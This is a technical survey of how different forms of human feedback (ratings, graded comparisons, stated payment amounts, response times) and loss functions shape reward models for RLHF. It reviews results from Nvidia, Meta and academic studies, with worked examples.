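The study also asked 20 people to spend half an hour on ratings and half an hour on comparisons. They gave 14.0 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and the robots trained on ratings did as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites the study as evidence that ratings take less mental effort than comparisons. However, the participants used only two rating levels, so the result applies more to binary feedback than to finer scales.

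Kreutzer and colleagues used ratings to adapt a German-English translation system to TED talks. They adjusted for differences in how raters used the scale, averaged the results, and trained a regression reward model on them. Reinforcement learning with this model raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 27.0 to 28.1. A reward model trained on comparisons raised it to 27.8. Ratings also did better than comparisons when the researchers derived both from an automatic quality score, so their advantage didn't depend on how consistently people gave them. But both reward models also learned from about 90,000 automatically scored translations, so it's hard to say how much the human ratings contributed.

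Kreutzer and colleagues recount an earlier attempt to improve product-title translations with 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from an online shop's users. The attempt failed, and the researchers blamed unreliable ratings.

PPO on ratings has produced modest results for chatbots. In HelpSteer2, Nvidia trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the weighted sum of three attributes, normalized using one mean and standard deviation for the whole dataset. The model's score on MT Bench, a set of two-part questions graded by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. Its Arena Hard score rose from 39.6 to 39.9, well within the margin of error, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. The researchers suspected that the TruthfulQA score fell because the training prompts had too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test.

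Nvidia later used the same reward model for PPO on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The Arena Hard score fell from 55.7 to 49.3, whereas PPO with a reward model trained on comparisons raised it to 58.6. The average answer shrank from 1,729 to 1,506 characters with the ratings model and grew to 1,843 with the comparison model. This fits Nvidia's argument that predicting verbosity separately keeps a reward model from giving answers higher scores just for being long. But the two reward models differed in more than their feedback. The ratings model was older and scored 88.8 on RewardBench, against 94.1 for the comparison model. The comparison model was also initialized from a model trained on helpfulness ratings, so its better result isn't evidence against ratings in general.

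## Comparisons that say how much better one response is

Nvidia's annotators marked one response in each pair as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. The basic Bradley-Terry loss treats all three grades the same, so a developer who wants to use the distinction needs a different loss.

### Four losses for one pair

Suppose an annotator compares two answers about a medicine and marks the first "much better" because the second recommends a dangerous dose. The reward model currently scores them 1.5 and 0.5. The difference, d, is 1, and the plain loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31.

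In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta subtracted a margin m from the difference:

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

Meta tried two sets of margins for four grades that ran from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The larger margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the smaller ones were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, the loss for the medicine pair is −log σ(−2), or 2.13.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia multiplied the loss by the grade instead, with m equal to 1, 2 or 3:

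scaled loss = −m · log σ(d)

For the medicine pair this gives 3 × 0.31, or 0.94. Multiplying by 3 has the same effect as putting the pair into the training data three times.

Soft labels replace the certain win with a probability p:

soft-label loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

A developer might set p to 95% for the top grade and to 85%, 75% and 65% for the grades below it. At 95%, the loss for the medicine pair is 0.36.

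The developer has to choose the numbers in all three methods. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead learns them from the data by applying the ordered logit model to the difference between two rewards. Three grades in each direction and a tie make seven levels, which need six cutpoints. Suppose the learned cutpoints are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the reward difference is 1. The probability of "much better" is then σ(1 − 2.5), or 18%, and the loss is 1.70.

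The table compares the results. The last column gives the size of the gradient, which is how hard training pushes the two rewards apart.

| Loss | Calculation | Value | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(1) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin of 3 | −log σ(1 − 3) | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Scaled by 3 | −3 · log σ(1) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft label of 95% | −0.95 · log σ(1) − 0.05 · log σ(−1) | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Ordinal, top cutpoint at 2.5 | −log σ(1 − 2.5) | 1.70 | 0.82 |

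The soft label pushes the two rewards apart less strongly than the plain loss does because its loss is lowest at a limited difference, 2.94, where σ(d) is 95%. Beyond that, it would pull the rewards back together. For the lower grades, the loss is lowest at differences of 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. With the other losses, a larger difference always lowers the loss for this pair.

For the top grade, the ordinal loss is a margin loss with a learned margin, but the two differ for lower grades. If an annotator marks a pair "slightly better" and the reward model scores the winner 4 higher, the margin loss with m = 1 is 0.05. The ordinal loss is 3.07, because a difference of 4 is far above the 0.5 to 1.5 range for "slightly better". Only the ordinal loss and soft labels can correct a reward model that overestimates a small preference.

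Margins and scaling also affect the size of the reward differently. Suppose 73% of annotators call the first answer "much better" and 27% say the same of the second. The plain loss is lowest when the answers' rewards differ by 1. The scaled loss is lowest at the same difference, because scaling multiplies the loss from both groups of annotators by 3. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at a difference of about 3.5. Scaling therefore changes how much a pair counts in training, while a margin directly enlarges the reward difference that PPO will act on.

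### What the grades add to accuracy

Meta found that margins made its reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner. Larger margins helped more on those pairs but made the model less accurate on pairs of similar responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later dropped the margin because the improvement had shrunk as the amount of data grew.

Wang and colleagues compared three of the losses on the same data. The plain and margin models both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and the scaled model scored 92.7. When each model started from one already trained on helpfulness ratings, the scaled model scored 93.7, the margin model 93.0 and the plain model 92.7.

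The researchers' explanation is that scaling puts more of the loss on serious mistakes. If the reward model scores the worse answer in a "much better" pair 3 points higher, the scaled loss is 9.15 and the margin loss is 6.00. If it scores the better answer 1 point higher, the scaled loss is 0.94 and the margin loss is 2.13. Scaling also gives less weight to slight preferences, which annotators are more likely to get wrong.

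A lead of 1.2 points is weak evidence, though, because the team used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each model to report. The scaled model did better than the plain one on the hardest chat responses (83.5 against 80.3) but worse on reasoning (96.0 against 97.9). When the team used the same three losses in DPO, the resulting chatbots scored almost the same on Arena Hard (52.8 for the plain loss, 52.6 for the margin and 52.9 for scaling). All three scored below the starting model's 55.7.

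Annotators also find it hard to agree on a grade. Agreement on the raw graded comparisons was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nvidia raised this to 0.84 by averaging the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart. A developer with only one judgement per pair can't filter this way and has to train on much noisier grades.

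### Testing learned cutpoints

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. The best-performing version of their method uses symmetric cutpoints, so "much better" covers the same range of differences whichever response is preferred. This version had the highest RewardBench average in three of the six settings, the scaled loss in two and soft labels in one. Its average over all six was 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the scaled loss, 75.4% for the margin loss and 73.8% for soft labels.

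These results come from single training runs, and another experiment in the same study suggests how much such runs can vary. The researchers moved training labels up or down by one level. With 75% of labels moved, the RewardBench average fell from 84.3% to 80.8%, but with all of them moved it was 84.6%. They considered these differences too small to be meaningful, yet several of the gaps in score between the losses are no larger. The experiment also suggests that exact grades contribute little to accuracy on RewardBench, which tests only whether the better response gets the higher reward.

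The study also tested an all-threshold loss, which adds a penalty for every cutpoint on the wrong side of the reward difference. The method averaged 75.3% over the six settings. The printed formula gives "slightly better" the same loss as a tie. If the code has the same fault, the method is worth testing again.

On RewardBench, the symmetric model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. When it was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.501, compared with 3.827 for the Bradley-Terry model. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the symmetric model's mistakes are mild and occur on ambiguous pairs.

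The fall in the error margin doesn't establish this, because the researchers measured it in each model's own reward units. Dividing the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would produce the same fall without changing any rankings. The ordinal method penalizes large cutpoints, which also keeps the rewards small, because training could otherwise keep lowering the loss by enlarging the rewards and cutpoints together. The plain model had no such penalty. The researchers also trained for eight passes over the data. At OpenAI and Nvidia, passes after the first had caused overfitting, which inflates a plain model's margins.

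A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margin by its typical reward difference on the pairs it ranks correctly. This matters for PPO because a developer can undo any overall change in reward scale by adjusting β. Smaller errors therefore make training safer only if they are also smaller relative to the model's reward differences on correctly ranked pairs.

The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, so the fall from 433 to 282 errors is better evidence. But the 282 is hard to reconcile with the main results. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors mean an accuracy of about 91%, while the same method scores 84.3% in the main results. The 84.3% is an average of four equally weighted categories, which may explain part of the gap.

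The most direct test of the method is to predict the grades of new pairs. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Among models trained with the other losses and fitted with cutpoints afterwards, the best results were 16.1% for the exact grade and 48.7% for within one grade.

Those baselines did worse than a program that always answers "tie". Such a program would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time, because about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs are ties after averaging and another 33% are slight preferences. The baselines probably did worse because the researchers fitted their cutpoints to reward differences on the training pairs, which a model can memorise. Compared with always answering "tie", the symmetric model has learned something about strength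 of preference, but it still misses the exact grade in seven cases out of ten.

### When wins select the wrong model

A grade may also mean different things on different prompts. "Much better" could describe correcting the spelling in a recipe or removing a dangerous dose from a medical answer. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that a developer needs to know the relative value of such improvements, and that comparisons can't provide it. Their argument has four steps.

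1. A comparison records only which of two responses to the same prompt wins.
2. The models a developer can actually train are not all equally good on every prompt, so choosing one may mean accepting a loss on one prompt for a gain on another.
3. Two people can agree about every comparison but disagree about which prompts matter most, and therefore prefer different models.
4. These two people would provide identical data, so an algorithm that sees only wins would choose the same model for both, and one of them would get the wrong model.

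Whitfill and Slocum prove, using just two models and two prompts, that no algorithm that uses only which response won can always find the preferred model. In their illustration with three prompts, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other makes minor improvements to spelling and style on the remaining two. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and the minor improvements 0.2 each, the first model is far better.

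The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is only about what an algorithm can guarantee. An algorithm that uses only which response won each comparison may still choose correctly most of the time, particularly if important and unimportant improvements usually occur together.

To see whether the trade-offs in the second step occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs rose. Some of those increases may come from overfitting rather than a real conflict between prompts. PPO involves a trade-off in any case, because the reward difference on each prompt determines how far the policy moves from the starting model. If the spelling correction and the medical correction get the same reward difference, PPO rewards the policy equally for making either one.

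### Strength from repeated choices

The proof assumes that a person always makes the same choice between two responses. Real annotators are inconsistent, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this inconsistency to measure the strength of a preference. Comparisons can therefore reveal that strength if the model describes the inconsistency correctly and enough people judge each pair.

Whitfill and Slocum reply that the noise model is wrong in the cases that matter. Almost everyone would choose a text without a spelling error over the same text with one, and almost everyone would choose the safe dose. If each preferred text wins 99% of the time, each pair gets the same reward difference, 4.6. But people are nearly unanimous about the spelling because the error is easy to see, not because it is important.

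Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this problem with a model in which each prompt has its own level of noise, q:

P(A beats B) = σ( (r_A − r_B) / q )

A reward difference of 4.6 with q = 1 gives the same 99% chance of choosing the higher-reward response as a difference of 46 with q = 10. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases, because choices depend only on the ratio of the reward difference to q. Knowing the size of a margin in reward units can help, but only if the prompt has several suitable comparisons, and most prompts in preference data have only one.

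Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate the scale from features of the prompt, such as its topic, and combine the estimate with margins based on the annotators' grades. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with one version of this method beat an otherwise matched DPO model in 68% and 65% of comparisons on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model. That version also corrected for response length, so the result doesn't show how much the estimated scale contributed. The researchers caution that the estimated scale may reflect errors in the models used to fit it, as well as the annotators' uncertainty.

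Preference datasets usually contain only one judgement per pair, which is too few to calculate what percentage of annotators prefer each response. A reward model partly makes up for this by learning from similar pairs. If annotators split on many pairs of recipes that differ only in length, the model can learn that length matters little, even though no two annotators saw the same pair.

Whitfill and Slocum's third objection to the Bradley-Terry model is weaker. They asked people how much various improvements were worth and found that the answers clustered more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would. This doesn't contradict the model, which assumes a logistic distribution for the random error in judging a pair but assumes nothing about how the true differences vary from one pair to another.

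### Weighting the prompts

A developer could keep ordinary comparisons and give important prompts more weight. For instance, multiplying the rewards on medical prompts by 10 would give those prompts more influence on PPO's updates. This is consistent with the theorem because the weights add information that the comparison results don't contain.

The weakness of this approach is that it applies one weight to everything about a prompt. Correcting a dangerous dose would count ten times as much, but so would correcting a spelling error in the same answer. Giving each pair its own weight would avoid this, but someone would then have to judge how much each improvement matters, which raters already do in a graded comparison.

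### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked for that judgement in money. Their labellers picked the better of two responses and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to match the amount w:

loss = ( (r_A − r_B) − w )²

If a labeller would pay $5 for the safe dose and 5 cents for the corrected spelling, the first reward difference should be 100 times the second. Money means the same thing on every prompt, while "much better" may not. The benefit depends on the training algorithm, since GRPO gives every prompt's rewards the same spread and would discard the relative amounts between prompts.

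Five labellers made more than 25,000 of these judgements on responses from two public datasets. They reported that saying how much better one response was took only about 6% to 10% longer than choosing the better one.

The amounts are hypothetical, since nobody paid them. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments were not very different, but that may not hold for a purchase as unusual as a better chatbot answer for a few cents. They sometimes asked labellers to value an improvement relative to a reference improvement instead of in money, and they mixed both kinds of answers in the dataset. In a small test, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

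Some labellers also gave larger amounts than others, so the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. As with ratings, this removes real differences between labellers along with differences in habit.

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the wins alone, using DPO, to check whether the amounts carried information. On held-out pairs, the first model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 56% lower. That model had an advantage because its training minimised this error. A comparison with a constant guess would also have helped, because a model that greatly exaggerates the differences can have a larger error than one that has learned nothing.

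### Training on stated amounts

Whitfill and Slocum's first training experiment tests their argument most directly. They used two models whose answers differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could judge the models as a whole. The labellers compared the answers, stated amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. In 401 cases, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 90% of the time, and training on wins did so 83% of the time. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time, and training on wins did so 33% of the time.

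Counting wins was therefore usually enough, but when the methods gave different results, ratings of how much better each response was were much more reliable. The experiment may exaggerate this advantage. The labellers who gave those ratings also chose the better model, and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The researchers had tried several designs in pilots and expanded the one with promising results.

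In the second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the labellers and supplied either its exact reward differences or only the winners. The chatbot trained on exact differences improved on the starting model's average reward by 50% more than the chatbot trained only on winners. It did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. People don't report the strength of their preferences perfectly, but this result shows how much that information could help if they did.

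The third experiment used the labellers' real judgements to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows how often each version favoured the preferred response in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Trained on wins | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
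| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on amounts did better on important pairs and worse on stylistic ones, which fits the theory. But both models scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. The figures also changed a great deal with the KL penalty, β. On the unweighted measure, the model trained on amounts scored 65% with β at 0.01 and 34% with β at 0.25. On Arena Hard, it scored 5.9% and the model trained on wins scored 3.8%, a difference of only about ten answers out of 500.

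All three experiments used DPO or a variant of it. They support the claim that information about preference strength helps when a model has to choose between improvements, but they don't yet show that it makes a better reward for PPO.

### Asking which preference is stronger

A person doesn't have to state a number to say that one improvement matters more than another. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking which of two preferences is stronger. An annotator might judge that the preference for the safe dose is stronger than the preference for the shorter egg recipe. The reward difference for the medicine pair should then be larger than the one for the recipes:

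loss = −log σ( d_stronger − d_weaker )

Training treats the weaker difference as a fixed margin because it could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference, for example by giving the longer recipe a higher reward. The method also keeps the margin within a set range because unlimited margins made training unstable.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't rule this method out, because the annotator compares improvements on different prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1955 result showing that, under reasonable assumptions, these comparisons are enough to determine every reward difference up to a common scale. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that developers need to know how important improvements are relative to each other, but annotators can tell them this without using numbers.

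Chittepu and colleagues tested the idea on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's AI-generated scores to decide which preference was stronger. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model picked the better response in new pairs about 8 percentage points more often than the best baseline. When the researchers paired preferences at random, strong preferences appeared more often, and the model picked the better response less often but wrote better responses. When an AI model was the annotator, only the written responses improved. Researchers have yet to test whether people can reliably compare a medical correction with a better recipe.

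### Response time

People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the time an annotator takes may indicate how strong the preference is, without any extra work from the annotator. But the time also depends on the annotator's usual speed and the length of the responses. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore compare times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those of a single annotator, and use only the order of the times.

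Suppose an annotator takes 5 seconds over the medicine pair and 20 seconds over the egg recipes. ResponseRank puts the medicine pair first, the egg pair second and a fixed value of 0 last, then applies the Plackett-Luce model to the reward differences. If these are 2 and 1, the probability of this order is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰)

or 49%. Training raises this probability, which makes the difference for the faster choice larger than the difference for the slower one. The fixed value of 0 keeps both differences positive, so the chosen response still gets the higher reward. With only one comparison in the group, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

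In simulations where response times depended on preference strength, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data. It failed with real times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot responses. The researchers suspect that the times were misleading because annotators also had to grade their preferences and explain them. Reading may be a more general problem. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed only three to five seconds to compare two short clips, but people comparing long written answers probably spend most of their time reading.

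The same experiment compared two other measures of preference strength, using MultiPref, which has four judgements of each pair. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how many annotators agreed, the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, rose by 3.0 points over the Bradley-Terry model. Ranking pairs by the annotators' own grades of "slight" or "clear" raised it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Both results are averages over 30 training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this area. They suggest that agreement among annotators measures strength better than stated grades do, at least for ranking responses, but a developer has to pay for four judgements of every pair.

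## Whether ratings and comparisons of the same responses agree

If ratings and comparisons measure the same quality, then when one person rates egg recipe A a 5 and recipe B a 4, another person who compares the two should choose A. In one study of real responses, the ratings and comparisons didn't match for most pairs, but in another they had a correlation of 0.90.

### Different people for each form

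In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) studied 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen compared the responses in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers then counted the higher-rated response in each pair as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The table shows the share of pairs with each combination of rating and comparison results.

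| Ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. In 45.0%, one gave a tie and the other a choice, a mild inconsistency that can occur when a reader rates two recipes 5 but still prefers the shorter one. In only 14.2%, the response with the higher rating lost the comparison. When both methods produced a winner, they agreed 66% of the time.

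That is still weak agreement, since coin flips would agree 50% of the time. Agreement over all pairs is 40.6%, not far above the 33% or so expected from two unrelated sets of judgements with the same numbers of ties and wins.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they rate and when they compare. In one of their examples, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under a long list of rules. The raters gave one response a 4 and the other a 2, because the second broke more of the rules. Two of three comparers chose the lower-rated response, and one of them called the higher-rated one "kind of boring in comparison". But the study doesn't establish a general pattern. According to its abstract, raters favour dense responses and comparers favour accuracy, yet in this example the raters penalised density.

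### The same people for both forms

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness ratings and the graded preference for the same pair. When annotators called one response "much better", its rating was usually 3 or 4 points higher.

Bansal and colleagues used a stricter measure than correlation. If two responses have equal ratings but annotators call one "slightly better", the correlation barely falls, but their measure counts the pair as inconsistent. Nvidia's percentages allow a rough count under the stricter rule. About 27% of its pairs had equal ratings, and annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of those, or 12% of all pairs. Another 7.4% had unequal ratings but no overall preference. In total, about 20% of pairs were tied on either the ratings or the comparison but not both, compared with 45% in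 the crowdworkers' data.

The design of the study probably explains much of the remaining gap. Nvidia's annotators rated both responses and then compared them in the same sitting, and someone who has just given A a 4 and B a 3 is unlikely to choose B. The annotators also could not call the responses equal, and Nvidia averaged and filtered their judgements.

The filtering raised agreement between annotators from 0.489 to 0.843, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Nvidia also excluded from the training data pairs that averaged to no preference, which raised agreement to 0.878. As with Nvidia's ratings, part of the rise comes from removing conflicting judgements.

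Neither study isolates the effect of whether people rate or compare responses. Bansal and colleagues used different people for ratings and comparisons, and Nvidia's annotators could remember their ratings when they compared the same responses.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

People often disagree even when they give the same form of feedback, so the 59.4% disagreement rate should be read against a baseline. For comparisons, Bansal and colleagues scored one person's choice against the majority of three others, with full credit for a match and half credit when one side chose a response and the other called a tie. The average score was 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%, from 40.6% matches plus half of the 45.0% that paired a tie with a choice.

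The raters therefore agreed with the comparers about as well as the comparers agreed with one another. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the one for raters against comparers combined three people's judgements on each side, which should have reduced the noise and raised the score. Asking for ratings rather than comparisons may still have some effect, but two groups of comparers would probably have produced much of the same inconsistency.

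Another of the study's results fits this interpretation. When people rated both responses side by side, the resulting preferences differed from those based on separate ratings for 58% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to people paying attention to different things when they see two responses together, but random variation could have the same effect. Ties also often cause disagreement when everyone gives the same form of feedback. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie while another chose a response.

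Even one person's ratings of the same response can vary widely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

With an AI judge, researchers can keep the judge the same and change only whether it rates or compares responses. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models score and compare answers to 650 questions. Some pairs were easy, with answers from models of very different ability, and others were hard, with both answers from the same model. The researchers also repeated every comparison with the answers in the opposite order, which shows how often a judge contradicts itself when both judgments are comparisons. The table gives the results for two of the judges.

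| Judge and pairs | Comparison changed with the order | Scores and comparison disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, easy | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat, hard | 43.6% | 58.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, easy | 7.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, hard | 25.0% | 67.5% |

On hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat's comparisons were so unstable that switching from comparisons to scores added only 15 percentage points of disagreement. Gemini-2.5-Pro's comparisons were more stable, but its scores often disagreed with them. Tied scores may explain part of this mismatch, since Feng and colleagues counted a pair as consistent only if the higher-scoring answer won the comparison. Human judges were also unreliable on hard pairs. When two graduate students compared the same pair in opposite orders, they disagreed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones.

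*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair test with people. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting rated paintings from 1 to 5, then compared the same paintings in pairs after a two-day break. After the researchers converted the ratings into choices, agreement between experts was 0.31 for ratings and 0.37 for comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper wrongly says that the annotators in *Peering Through Preferences* also gave both ratings and comparisons.

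Comparisons were therefore somewhat less noisy, but the experts spent about 108 hours on them and only 7 on ratings. Zhao and colleagues checked that the advantage persisted with equal numbers of judgements, but they did not check whether it persisted with equal time. They could have used the hours spent on comparisons to collect ratings from about 15 times as many raters. The reported figures measure how well experts agreed with each other, not how often an expert's comparisons contradicted the same expert's ratings.

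### Choices between equally rated responses

Of the pairs whose two responses received equal ratings, 45.5% still had a preferred response. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings, and some of these preferences surely reflect such differences.

But Nvidia's procedure can also create a preference where none exists. Nvidia collected three to five judgements per pair and kept the three most similar. Annotators couldn't record a tie, so those who saw no difference between two responses might have marked one "slightly better" at random. If they all did this, three annotators would pick the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would. All these cases would count as consistent preferences. Nvidia also told annotators to choose the shorter of two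 otherwise equal responses, which would make such agreement more common. The 45.5% is therefore not a good estimate of how often equally rated responses differ in quality.

Comparisons can also depend on features that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave four AI judges pairs of responses that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. When asked only how well the responses followed the instructions, the judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs, but called only 2% to 7% ties when comparing the responses directly. In another test, making a judge's lower-ranked response more assertive, wordy or flattering reversed about 35% of comparisons and 9% of rankings based on scores.

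Scores look more robust here, but perhaps partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives most responses a 6 will ignore a flattering tone but may also miss a small factual error. Training on scores can therefore miss small differences between responses, while training on comparisons can reward irrelevant ones.

### Agreement on average

Survey researchers had asked whether ratings and comparisons agree as measures of people's values. Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, used an experiment from a 1980 national survey of American adults. Parents judged 13 qualities in children, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Randomly chosen groups either picked the most and least important qualities or rated each one from 1 to 5.

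*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a paper on the same experiment, reports a correlation of 0.97 between the average order of the values in the rankings and in the ratings. Honesty came first in both. But the two methods showed different patterns among individual parents. Parents who ranked independence higher tended to rank obedience lower, while parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The correlation in the ratings was 0.68, which the paper attributes to some parents rating everything highly. Education, income and other background characteristics explained 44% of the variation in how much parents valued independence when they ranked, and 27% when they rated.

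The paper favors rankings for this reason, although ranking itself creates some of the opposition between qualities, because moving one up pushes another down. *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) later presented evidence that ratings were more valid.

For chatbots, this suggests that two forms of feedback could rank several models in the same order while disagreeing about many individual responses. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of annotators using the same form of feedback often disagreed about individual items but ranked six models identically. With ten models, however, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the ranking 86% of the time. Averages are also less helpful for a reward model, which has to score each response.

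### How the form of a test affects its winner

Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on ratings, with a regression loss, and another on comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss. They used feedback from GPT-3.5 because they had too little human feedback. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against answers from an older OpenAI model, either by rating or by comparing. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca response.

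| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on comparisons seemed twice as effective as training on ratings when people judged the responses by comparing them, but that advantage disappeared when people rated them instead. The ratings model then led by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points on each win rate. Ties may also have reduced the gains measured by ratings, because the researchers counted a tie as half a win, which pulls every win rate towards 50%. But ties alone would have shrunk both models' gains by a similar factor, and only the gain from training on comparisons fell much.

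The reversal was clearer when the researchers used a different reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The model trained on comparisons won by 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge compared responses, and the one trained on ratings won by 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge rated them. A reversal also occurred when the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both models with the same loss, so the loss can't fully explain it. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training feedback, so the reward models may have learned how GPT-3.5 in particular tends to rate and compare. When the researchers trained Alpaca itself on the selected responses, the gaps shrank to about one percentage point in each direction.

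A benchmark based on comparisons may therefore overstate the benefit of training on comparisons. In Nvidia's PPO results, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the Arena Hard score, and the older model trained on ratings lowered it. Arena Hard's judge compares answers, so the form of the test may have contributed to that gap, along with the differences between the reward models. A developer who wants to know which feedback works better should test the resulting chatbots with both ratings and comparisons and report the ties. For tasks such as code or arithmetic, automatically checking whether the answer is right avoids the problem.

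## Combining thumbs, ratings and comparisons in one reward model

A developer often has several forms of feedback, such as users' thumbs and annotators' ratings and comparisons, mostly on different responses. To train one reward model on all of them, the developer can convert every judgement to a comparison, train on one form after another, give each form its own output on a shared network, or fit a single reward that predicts every judgement.

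### Converting everything to comparisons

A developer can convert ratings into comparisons and use the Bradley-Terry loss for the whole dataset. For example, if a rater gives egg recipe A a 5 and recipe B a 4, the developer records a win for A. This is simple, but it discards much of the information in the ratings. A 5 against a 4 counts the same as a 5 against a 1, and two 4s produce no winner. The conversion can also record a win for the worse recipe if a strict rater scores the better one and a lenient rater scores the other.

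Equal ratings can stay in the data as ties. For people's judgements of image quality, *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) gives each of two equally rated images half a vote and uses direct comparisons only to order images within the same rating level. If egg recipes A and B are both rated 4 and A then wins a comparison, the votes are 1.5 to 0.5, and the best-fitting reward difference is log 3, or about 1.10.

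In early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found ratings converted into comparisons "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people who score responses individually have different expectations from people who choose between them, so the conversion misses preferences that a direct comparison would reveal.

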